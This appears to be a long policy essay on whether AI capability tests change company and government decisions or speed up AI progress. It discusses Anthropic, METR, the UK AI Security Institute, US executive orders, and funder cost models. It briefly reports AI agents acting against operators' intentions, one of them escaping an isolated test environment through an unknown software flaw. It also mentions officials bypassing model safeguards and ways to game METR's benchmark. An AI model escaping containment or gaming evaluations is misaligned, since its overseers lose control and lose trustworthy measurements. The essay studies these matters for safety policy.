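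Company documents can give a biased account of why a company did or didn't add a safeguard. Companies look responsible when they credit a new safeguard to testing, and they have a reason to emphasize the tests a model passed when they add no safeguard. They also have little reason to announce that a test changed nothing, so published cases probably make measurements look more influential than they are.

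Outside review helps, but the company sets its limits. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of automated research and found that the published evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and that METR still agreed the risk was very low. A company's conclusion can therefore be right even when outsiders cannot examine the reasons for it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

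Events can also matter more than tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic did not broadly slow development in response. The incidents changed the company's stated belief, but a funder assessing decision value would still need to find an action that followed.

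Some company statements deserve more trust than others. Anthropic had little reason to invent its admission that it chose the ASL-3 safeguards before testing Opus 4, because the admission makes its tests look less important. Its admission that thresholds were ambiguous is harder to judge, because that admission also helped justify a weaker policy. The most reliable evidence is a plan with a date on it, such as the safeguards Anthropic described in October 2024. If companies also recorded their intended decisions just before each major test, outsiders could compare them with what the companies did after seeing the results.

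## Whether test results have moved governments

A test result would have the most decision value if a law required action whenever a model reached a given score, because a company can't rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own commitments when they become inconvenient. The main AI laws in the United States and Europe contain few such requirements. They mostly use computing power and revenue to decide which companies have duties, and let those companies choose how to respond to a test result.

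### Who the laws cover

The table compares four laws with an American executive order from June 2026. The computing figures are the number of operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Law or order | Who has duties | Where a capability result enters |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Thresholds in the company's own framework |
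| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers with revenue above $500 million | The company's own framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers | Similar, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | The European Commission can add a smaller model partly because of its benchmark results |
| United States, Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, because taking part is voluntary | A classified cyber test decides which models qualify |

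The Illinois law is the first state law to include such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A new test can't change whether the three state laws cover a company, so it has no value for that decision. Even if a test showed that a model trained with a tenth of California's compute limit was as good at hacking as models above the limit, the smaller model would still fall outside the definition.

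The result could still matter through the company's framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to follow the framework. This makes an if-then commitment harder to ignore. But the company chooses its thresholds and can change them later if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic says it meets such requirements through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A funder therefore needs to check that the threshold a test would inform is in a document with legal force.

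Legislators have good reasons to prefer computing power, which a developer can estimate before a model exists and which is harder to dispute than an ambiguous biology score. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and a test of models just below the limit could inform that recommendation. The European Commission can act more directly, by bringing a smaller model under the stricter rules after considering its benchmark results, its number of users and several other criteria.

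### A threshold set by a classified test

The executive order is the only case in the table where a test score determines which models are covered. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then sets the capability level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

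A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order also says that this part does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. A test loses part of its value when the scheme is voluntary, just as it does when a company ignores some positive results.

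Secrecy also prevents a funder outside government from working out whether a proposed test could move a model across the order's threshold. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out that the order doesn't explain which factors will determine the threshold. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A funder would have to ask the officials, who might not be free to answer. One advantage of the secrecy is that developers can't easily train towards a test they haven't seen.

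The order itself may have been a response to test results. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The order followed within about two months and deals mainly with cybersecurity. But its text contains no reference to any model or test, and the only reason given is that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". The Mythos results therefore pass the first test of influence, on timing, but fail the second on the published text, although people who worked on the order might recall that the results influenced it.

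### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The American government can also act without a company's voluntary cooperation. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that three days later the company announced it would disable both models for all users, because the government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals on national security grounds.

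There are at least three accounts of why the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models. The Commerce Department acted after officials reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in reacting to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The Congressional Research Service later described the case as one of a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". Anthropic said that the government had given it no specific details of the concern, according to *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

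Of recent cases, this one comes closest to a test result triggering a compulsory government action. If the press reports are right, the finding came before the order, and at least some officials regarded it as a reason for the order. The third test is harder because, if the senior official is also right, the same finding would have led to no order had Anthropic responded differently. The finding would then have been necessary but not sufficient, and its effect would have depended on a relationship that test designers don't control.

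The case also shows how much speed matters. The order came three days after the release, while the Active Site biology trial took eight weeks to run and months to report. The finding concerned whether people could get around a model's safeguards, which a benchmark of the model's abilities wouldn't have revealed.

A quick response may still be a mistake. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts soon asked the administration to lift the restriction, arguing that it could help America's adversaries. The restriction had also cut off access for people who defend networks. A funder who counts every government reaction as a success would score this order highly even if it made no one safer.

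### Results that led to a programme and to advice

A less dramatic British case has a clearer link between result and decision. In October 2026 the government said it would extend its use of advanced AI in cyber defence, after two pilots had helped it find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives the pilots as the basis for the extension, so they pass the first two tests. They probably pass the third too, since a failed pilot would have made the extension hard to justify. The vulnerability count would be more informative if the government had reported how many of the same vulnerabilities ordinary scanning software would have found.

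In early December the British government agreed with the NSA that recent breakthroughs by leading AI companies might seriously threaten encryption, though the danger was neither imminent nor widespread. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that American officials and technology companies stressed the need to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The United States had already published standards for it in 2024, so the discoveries added urgency to an existing policy. Like the mathematical results that changed Dwarkesh Patel's forecast, they had this effect without a benchmark.

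None of these cases involved a government that published a capability threshold in advance, saw a model cross it and then took a compulsory step. Such a case would be the strongest evidence of decision value.

### A briefing that shaped the British agenda

Test results can also influence which problems a government discusses. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on them in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency.

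Burnham gave a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) as one of his reasons. The letter was dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham quotes the institute's warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute added that it was highly uncertain about this. It also judged that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

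The letter passes the second test easily, since Burnham said of the day's announcement, "It has come from the AI Security Institute." The dates are less favourable, because Burnham had promised in September, more than two months before the letter, to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He had probably also heard the institute's views earlier, since a government is unlikely to design a Cabinet committee and an international proposal overnight. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions conversations with the institute over the preceding days.

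Burnham had other reasons for the announcement. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and said that some people in the industry were asking for intervention. Days earlier, attackers had hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with help from AI. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from better detection or more willingness to report, but Burnham clearly treated it as a sign that something had changed. With so many causes, the whole announcement can't be attributed to the letter. The letter more plausibly affected the emphasis on AI that builds its own successors, one of its main subjects.

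The passages that Burnham quoted give the institute's judgement of a large body of evidence and contain no test scores. The prime minister relied on that judgement. A new test could therefore influence a head of government who never hears of it, if the specialists who write the briefing find it convincing.

METR's assessment of Anthropic seems to have come up at the same hearing in a different way. Liam Byrne, a committee member, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, and he asked whether AI companies would accept the new principles. The redactions had become an argument for more openness, and METR's figures alone might not have provided one.

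The day after the hearing, AISI published its finding that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network. The announcement can't have been a response to that publication, although AISI is part of the government and ministers may have known the result in advance. Burnham had also said before the publication that a national plan for cyber defence would appear on 9 December. Anyone who later compares the dates could easily mistake the result for the cause of the plan.

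### Results cited for decisions already taken

Officials also use results to support what they are already doing. On 7 September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about an AISI finding from May (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Narayan then described the risk that capabilities would advance faster than controls and said, "That is why the Government is already acting."

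Much of the action he listed predated the finding. The government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 and published its £210 million Government Cyber Action Plan in January 2026. Earlier tests may have influenced those measures, but the May result couldn't have, so it fails the first test for them. A reader of the statement could still think that the result prompted them.

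The United States is a similar case. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian centre for testing AI, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Bureaus of his department had already banned DeepSeek from government devices by March, according to Reuters.

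A result that arrives after a decision can still help the policy survive a change of minister or persuade a legislature to keep paying for it. But a funder who counts citations in official documents will include these cases, so they should check when the government first announced each measure.

Narayan's statement gave more space to incidents than to test scores. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported AI agents doing things their operators hadn't intended. In one case, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. The minister said he wanted lessons from these incidents to inform the country's cybersecurity rules, and that the government would consider whether to clarify or strengthen protections for autonomous AI. He attributed the new policy work to the incidents, much as Anthropic cited security incidents when it raised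 its own risk estimate.

All the incidents happened during testing or development, so measuring a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous. AISI stopped the relevant work after its own incident and has begun to restrict internet access and monitor its tests in real time. A funder should include such precautions in the cost of a proposal.

### How people use benchmark scores

Official documents contain the reasons governments want to publish. Interviews can reveal how people use scores in ordinary work, but few researchers have done them. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 for *More than Marketing?* (2024). Eight worked on products, eight in research and only three in policy.

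All three groups used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed on whether a better score was enough to act on. In research it usually was, and one team leader said that a paper whose method didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People in product and policy often found the scores inadequate for important decisions. A policy researcher said that policy requires understanding a model's absolute capabilities, while benchmarks mainly show relative ones. In the safeguard example, the company could infer from a higher score than the last model's that danger had probably become more likely, but not whether the safeguard was now worth buying.

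In these interviews, bad scores had more influence than good ones. A steep fall could stop a model's development, which one engineer called a "hammer blow", while a good score didn't guarantee a release. But a software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. The two accounts may reflect different workplaces. In safety testing, a high score on a dangerous task is the bad result. If officials behave like the people interviewed, a test that can reveal a problem will influence them more than one that can only reassure them.

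Many participants wanted tests closer to how people would use a model, and several had built their own. One valued informal human testing because it would still work when new kinds of model made existing benchmarks obsolete. The sample is too small to show how common these views are. The researchers found participants partly through recommendations and social media, and three people can't represent policymakers.

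*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a careful official would struggle to check most scores. The researchers interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists between February and April 2026 (12 people according to the main text, ten according to the abstract) and used the interviews to design a standard format for reporting results. Ten interviewees raised or discussed how a single headline score hides differences between the parts of a benchmark.

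The researchers also examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. An official who must defend a decision in court or Parliament may reasonably hesitate to base it on such results. For some decisions, paying a second group to repeat an existing test could be worth more than paying for a new one.

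### More testing, but little obligation to act

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly" and that safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. It now saw government engagement as a long-term project that wouldn't happen by itself as AI became more capable.

Governments have done more since then, especially to expand testing. In October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) said that AISI had over a hundred technical experts. Britain's latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though the government hasn't said how much will go to testing. The United States now has a classified benchmark and an agency responsible for the threshold. But the executive order gives the decision to the NSA and only a consulting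 role to the standards agency that houses CAISI.

These institutions still depend on cooperation from companies. In September Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing of a model for the first time, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither company would give the institute its new models. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation, following work with the companies and the American government. Conner noted that the unpublished American framework might restrict what companies can share with other governments. Even an excellent British test would be worth little to ministers if the institute couldn't run it on the most important models.

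Narayan seems to accept that tests have limits. In late September he said that testing was not enough and that countries must strengthen their defences, according to Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. He announced the measures two weeks later, while AISI was still testing the newest models, so the government didn't wait for those results. Not waiting was sensible if better cyber defences were worth their cost whatever the tests found, but it also means that the tests had no decision value for those measures.

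In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. For advanced AI, the government has appointed inspectors before passing laws for them to enforce. They can tell ministers what a model can do, but they can't require a company to hand over the model or act on their findings.

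## Evidence that measuring a capability speeds it up

A test can be useful to AI developers, who have the staff and money to act on it at once, even if it doesn't change any minister's mind. Before it paid for benchmarks in 2023, Open Philanthropy considered the risk that they would speed up AI capabilities. Most of the debate since then has been about whether this acceleration is plausible, because hardly anyone has managed to measure it.

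### How a test can speed up progress

A benchmark gives developers a target. Researchers can see which changes raise the score and can publish or advertise a high score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls benchmarks coordination devices because the lasting ones define what counts as progress and help guide what researchers work on next.

Benchmarks may have favoured one kind of AI over others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that benchmarks helped deep learning displace rival methods from about 2014. Making a deep-learning model larger reliably raises its score, so researchers who needed a record score to get published had a good reason to choose deep learning. If that is right, benchmarks sped up the approach behind today's leading models and slowed its competitors. But deep learning might have won anyway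 because it worked.

A benchmark can also supply training tasks, especially when a computer can grade the answers. Keeping the answers secret doesn't fully prevent this, since a description of the tasks is enough for a developer to buy or generate similar ones.

A good result can reveal that a product is commercially possible. If a test showed that agents could do a fifth of an accountant's work, companies that had never considered accountants as customers might start building for them. This was one of Ajeya Cotra's stated worries when she was planning the 2023 calls for proposals. She also worried that better tests would help researchers see which changes to a model's design or training were working.

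Finally, high scores may attract investment. Dave and colleagues built a simulation with six AI developers, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers, in which money flows towards developers with high scores. The researchers built that link into the simulation, and the simulated funders draw on fixed pools of money. A new benchmark can therefore move money between developers but can't bring more into the industry, so the simulation can't show whether a benchmark would increase total investment. Someone deciding whether to fund a benchmark would want to know this if they were worried about speeding up a capability. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

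Evidence from real investors is anecdotal. The post *How to game the METR plot* reports its author's suspicion that METR's time-horizon chart has influenced significant investment decisions, but the author acknowledges not having been in any boardrooms.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's November 2026 assessment suggest that at least one developer thinks detailed results could help its rivals. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so Anthropic seems to have worried less about those than about the details. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, so this is only weak evidence that the details would have sped up anyone's progress.

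### How evidence of danger can slow developers down

The same result can make a developer more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), whose company profits from fast progress, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

When Anthropic later delayed its next large training run, it was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, according to a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) that cites Amodei's announcement. The reassignment could matter more than the delay, because the extra time is worth little if nobody uses it to make AI safer.

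Amodei called for a slower pace in response to a general picture of progress, so his call can't be attributed to any single test. Evidence of fast progress can also lead people to speed up. In the same call, Amodei argued that not building AI at all might leave it to authoritarian powers, and a reader who finds that convincing could respond to an alarming result by hurrying.

### Christiano's argument for sharing

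In 2023 Paul Christiano, then head of METR's parent organization, argued that sharing information about AI capabilities reduces risk even if it also increases investment. He meant tasks, results and descriptions of what agents did well and badly, including small improvements in agent design that testers couldn't easily separate from their findings. Readers challenged most of his premises.

Christiano began by doubting that faster progress on agents was bad. He had in mind agents that break a task into steps a person can follow. He thought that, for a given level of ability, a weaker model with more of this structure is safer than a stronger model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Oliver Habryka replied that developers would probably train agents end to end in complicated environments, which would make them very hard to audit. Christiano then clarified that he was defending only improvements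 to the structure around a model. Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning, much as Habryka expected, so Christiano's premise looks weaker than it did. Habryka nevertheless agreed that sharing capability information was good overall.

Christiano's next premise was that speeding up agents early would slow them down later. Companies were spending billions on larger models and comparatively little on agents, so a sudden burst of investment in agents could later produce a dangerous jump. If developers made the easy improvements sooner, fewer would be left for that burst. He guessed that each day of progress gained now would delay later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

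He also thought that a day later on was worth more, perhaps twice as much for technical safety research, because researchers would have more realistic systems to study. If *r* is the share of a day that comes back and *v* is the value of a later day relative to a day now, the net loss from one day of acceleration is

1 − *r* × *v*

With Christiano's guesses of 0.5 and 2, the loss is zero, which fits how he describes himself, as ambivalent. If *r* is 0.9, the acceleration produces a net gain of 0.8 of a day, and if *r* is 0, it loses the whole day.

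One reader objected that early investment also teaches people how to build agents, so they would make faster use of stronger models later. Another pointed out that the premise holds only if the next jump in capability isn't already catastrophic. Christiano himself noted that *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress and is probably negative in areas that already attract heavy investment. Agents were neglected in 2023 but are now a main product of the leading companies, so a funder considering an agent benchmark today shouldn't assume that any of the lost time will be recovered.

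The most important premise is that understanding reduces risk. Christiano expected developers to take too few precautions if they underestimated their own systems, for instance by protecting a model's weights too weakly against theft. He also expected dangerous capabilities to be a major driver of government policy. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut risk by "tens of percent", but acknowledged that this was hard to quantify. Events since then partly support his view. Anthropic prepared safeguards because it expected its models to reach a threshold, but governments have mostly responded to capability results with more testing and few compulsory measures.

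Christiano's last main premise was that information improves understanding more than it speeds up progress. People who work with language models already know roughly what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Progress also depends on chips, money and trained staff, which a test doesn't supply. And researchers tend to find useful ideas without help from testers. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that models do better when they reason step by step. In what he called a wild guess, Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

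This premise creates a tension, because investors are outsiders too. Christiano thought that most of the acceleration would come through greater interest and investment, not better research, and a published chart is most informative to people who can't judge a model themselves. He answered that enthusiasts were already spending so fast that additional money achieved less and less. That may still be true, but the effect of additional investment could differ for each new kind of product.

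In replies about particular tests, one reader asked whether people would soon have tried the same thing anyway. A careful test beforehand is clearly useful if they would have, but it is much harder to defend building a more capable agent than anyone else would have built. Another reader worried that companies would compete for the best result and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task across all models. A member of the testing team replied that the team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. METR's later time-horizon chart gives each model its own score, so it lacks this protection.

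Withholding results also has drawbacks. One reader thought it might leave safety researchers surprised by developments that people building AI were discussing openly.

### Cotra's survey of people worried about AI risk

Christiano believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tested a similar claim by asking whether Open Philanthropy should go ahead with its call for new capability measurements. Cotra was concerned about the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several funders can act alone, so the most optimistic one funds the project even when the others are right to think it harmful.

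Cotra emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed this, and said so in the email. Thirty people replied.

| Overall view of the call for proposals | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
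| No idea | 4 |

Support was more hesitant than it looks from these numbers. When asked for their first instinct, 11 of the 30 (37%) said they were torn or found the question complicated.

Nate Soares was one of the four with no idea. He thought there was a good chance that tests would give a false sense of security and miss the real problems, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding if they did reveal danger. He would have preferred immediate, firm limits on capabilities. He doubts the decision value of the information, an objection that would stand even if a test caused no acceleration.

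Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on what the grants would pay for. A $5 million training run on many different game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought runs costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance. On this view, a funder can speed up AI directly by paying for better agents, before anyone publishes a score. Another respondent was more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations than about general tests, because dangerous-capability evaluations have less to do with making models better.

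One commenter thought an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had considerable influence over funding in the field, chose whom to ask, and opened the email by saying she wanted to launch the project. The replies were not anonymous, so people who hoped for grants might have hesitated to object. Cotra is also married to Christiano, and ruled out grants to METR's predecessor under the call for that reason.

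These are serious flaws, but it would take a lot of hidden opposition to reverse the result. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the call, 25 of the 47 would still have supported it. Among those who replied, ten supporters would have had to conceal their doubts to bring support down to half. The respondents also had unusually strong reasons to fear acceleration. The survey can't show how much acceleration a benchmark causes, because the respondents had no better data on that than anyone else.

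### Training towards METR's tasks

METR's time horizon is a good place to look for such data because it gets so much attention. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could raise its score quite easily. During 2025 the leading models' time horizons were between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of these were hacking contests or machine-learning engineering, and METR's published descriptions show what each involves. A company could hire contractors to write similar tasks, or generate them, and train its models on them.

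The effect on the score could be large. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 75% of METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon was roughly twice as long. At success rates this high, completing a few more tasks can look like several months of progress.

METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 3.7 may show the same effect in reverse. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated time horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were hacking contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons. If so, a decision about one dangerous skill lowered a figure that many people treat as a measure of general AI progress.

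A METR staff member who co-wrote the original paper accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons. Another staff member fitted a different curve to the data and still found exponential growth, so the trend doesn't depend on METR's choice of curve.

None of this shows that METR's chart sped anything up. The post doesn't claim that companies trained their models to improve their time horizons, and suggests that they probably had other reasons to care about hacking and machine learning. OpenAI, for instance, openly targeted such skills in its Codex coding models. METR may have chosen tasks that companies were already working on.

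Even deliberate training towards the chart could have three effects. It might raise scores without making models much more useful, which would damage the measurement but not bring any danger closer. It might shift effort between skills, so that software engineering improved sooner and another skill later. Or it might make AI as a whole more capable, or speed up a skill that matters for catastrophe or for AI research itself, and this is the only acceleration a funder should worry about.

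### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The obvious study would compare progress on a capability before and after someone published a benchmark for it. Nobody seems to have done this convincingly. Dave and colleagues explain that it is hard to study how benchmarks change developers' behaviour because doing so requires knowing what would have happened without them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and compares two groups of those created since 2024: nine for which at least one of eight leading developers had reported a score, and ten for which none had. If developers were training towards the benchmarks they advertise, or reporting only flattering results, models should look more capable on the first nine. They did, but only by 0.12 units, which the paper equates to a sixth of a year's progress, though its central estimate of 0.55 units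 a year implies slightly more than a fifth. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, with *p*-values between 0.1 and 0.37, so the difference could easily be chance.

This is weak evidence against inflated scores, but not against acceleration. If training towards a popular benchmark made models better at everything, their scores would rise in both groups and the gap would stay at zero. Developers may also train towards benchmarks they never mention.

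A simple before-and-after study would have a worse problem, because people build benchmarks where they already expect progress. A test on which every model scores zero for five years is useless, so designers look for skills that models are just beginning to acquire. Suppose the odds of success on some kind of task quadruple every year, with or without a benchmark, and researchers publish a benchmark for it when the best model scores 5%.

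| Time | Best score |
|---|---|
| Two years before publication | 0.3% |
| One year before | 1.3% |
| Publication | 5% |
| One year after | 17% |
| Two years after | 46% |

The underlying rate of progress never changes, but the score rises by less than five percentage points in the two years before publication and by about 41 in the two years after. This makes it look as though the benchmark sped up progress. Real gains can be just as large. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one-year gains of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA and 67.3 on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, but neither figure measures how much models would have improved without the test.

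Converting scores to odds would remove that illusion, but not the one caused by timing. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that record scores tend to stagnate, then rise in unpredictable bursts. If designers can spot the start of a burst, progress will be faster after their benchmarks appear, even on a scale that treats every improvement equally.

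A comparison group would help test whether measuring a capability speeds it up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also mentions a METR finding that task lengths have grown at broadly similar rates across nine areas. If METR's famous software chart had drawn a lot of effort into software, we might expect software to have moved ahead of the other areas. But all nine areas had benchmarks, so we can't use the finding to estimate how fast an unmeasured skill would have improved. Attention to the software chart may also have sped up AI in general.

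A funder could get better evidence by paying for a set of similar benchmarks, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. Testers would run all of them on each new model and compare the trends in the two halves. Choosing at random would remove the bias that comes from picking promising skills to measure, but the comparison would miss any benefit that spread from the published tasks to the private ones. Until someone runs this experiment, a funder has to rely on judgement.

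### Pricing acceleration in days

Guesses are easier to compare when they share a unit. The expected cost of acceleration is

*P* × *D* × *C*

where *P* is the probability that the measurement changes what developers do, *D* is the number of days by which it would then bring dangerous capabilities forward, and *C* is the cost of one day. *D* should exclude any time that comes back later. It should also refer to the dangerous capability, because a company can reach a high benchmark score months earlier without bringing the danger forward by anything like as much.

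The table illustrates the several parts of the cost of a day, counting only the eight billion people alive today. It values a day of life at 50 cents, roughly what effective health charities spend to save one. Most people would pay far more for another day, so the figures are useful for comparing grants but understate what people would lose.

| Effect of one day's delay | Assumptions | Value |
|---|---|---|
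| A catastrophe would come a day later | 10% chance that AI kills everyone | +$0.4 billion |
| People have longer to prepare | An extra year cuts that chance by one percentage point, and people have 40 years left on average | +$1.6 billion |
| AI's medical benefits come a day later | If all goes well, AI prevents half of the 170,000 deaths a day, adding 20 years each | −$0.3 billion |

On these assumptions, bringing AI forward by a day costs about $1.7 billion. The $547,452 that Open Philanthropy recommended for Carnegie Mellon's benchmark would then equal the cost of less than half a minute of acceleration. The size of a grant is therefore a poor guide to its total cost, and no study could detect such a small acceleration.

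Even the sign of *C* is open to dispute. If an extra year cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and successful AI would prevent every death and add 40 years of life for each death prevented, a day's delay would do about $0.6 billion of harm. People also disagree widely about how much existential risk would be worth accepting to get advanced AI a year sooner. In one online discussion, a participant gave 0.1% after allowing for the chance that something would go wrong during a delay, but only about 0.002% without that allowance. Another participant guessed that society would accept about 0.01%. People who give great weight to future generations will usually care much more about the risk than about the delay.

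Anthropic's delayed training run gives a rough scale for *D*. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If a benchmark brought one company's training run forward by a week, the same ratio would bring dangerous capabilities forward by 8 to 12 hours. At $1.7 billion a day, even a 1% chance of this would have an expected cost of about $6 million to $9 million, more than ten times the Carnegie Mellon grant.

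The ratio is only a rough guide. It comes from a model with very uncertain inputs, and the model predicts such a small effect largely because Anthropic continued its other research during the delay. A public benchmark could influence every developer at once, and it might change the research itself instead of the date of one training run. Starting a run early also may not have the same effect, in reverse, as starting it late.

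Lifland also considers Anthropic's promise, made as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company kept this up while AI took over more and more of the research, Lifland expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. By these estimates, a two-week wait before using each model for research would have several times the effect of a six-week wait before one training run. Similarly, a benchmark that helps developers automate AI research could speed up AI progress much more than one that helps them improve a product.

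The same unit can also measure the value of a delay. A measurement with a 1% chance of causing a six-week delay like Anthropic's would be worth about $34 million to $52 million on the assumptions in the table. A funder can decide whether a measurement is more likely to speed AI up or slow it down without knowing the cost of a day, because that cost multiplies the speedup and the delay equally. The funder does need it to compare a net acceleration with the measurement's other benefits, such as a safeguard that a company would not otherwise have bought.

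## Scoring a proposed measurement

A funder who has estimated a measurement's benefits and its steering effect still has to combine those estimates into one decision about a grant. Funders of AI tests publish detailed criteria for applicants, but most concern the quality of the test, and few concern what anyone would do with the result.

### What funders ask of applicants

In 2025, Open Philanthropy called for proposals on capability testing, offering between $200,000 and $5 million per grant (*Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*). It required new benchmarks to be relevant to a global catastrophic risk, test agents, have construct validity, be hard enough to resist saturation, and follow good scientific practice, for example by keeping some tasks private.

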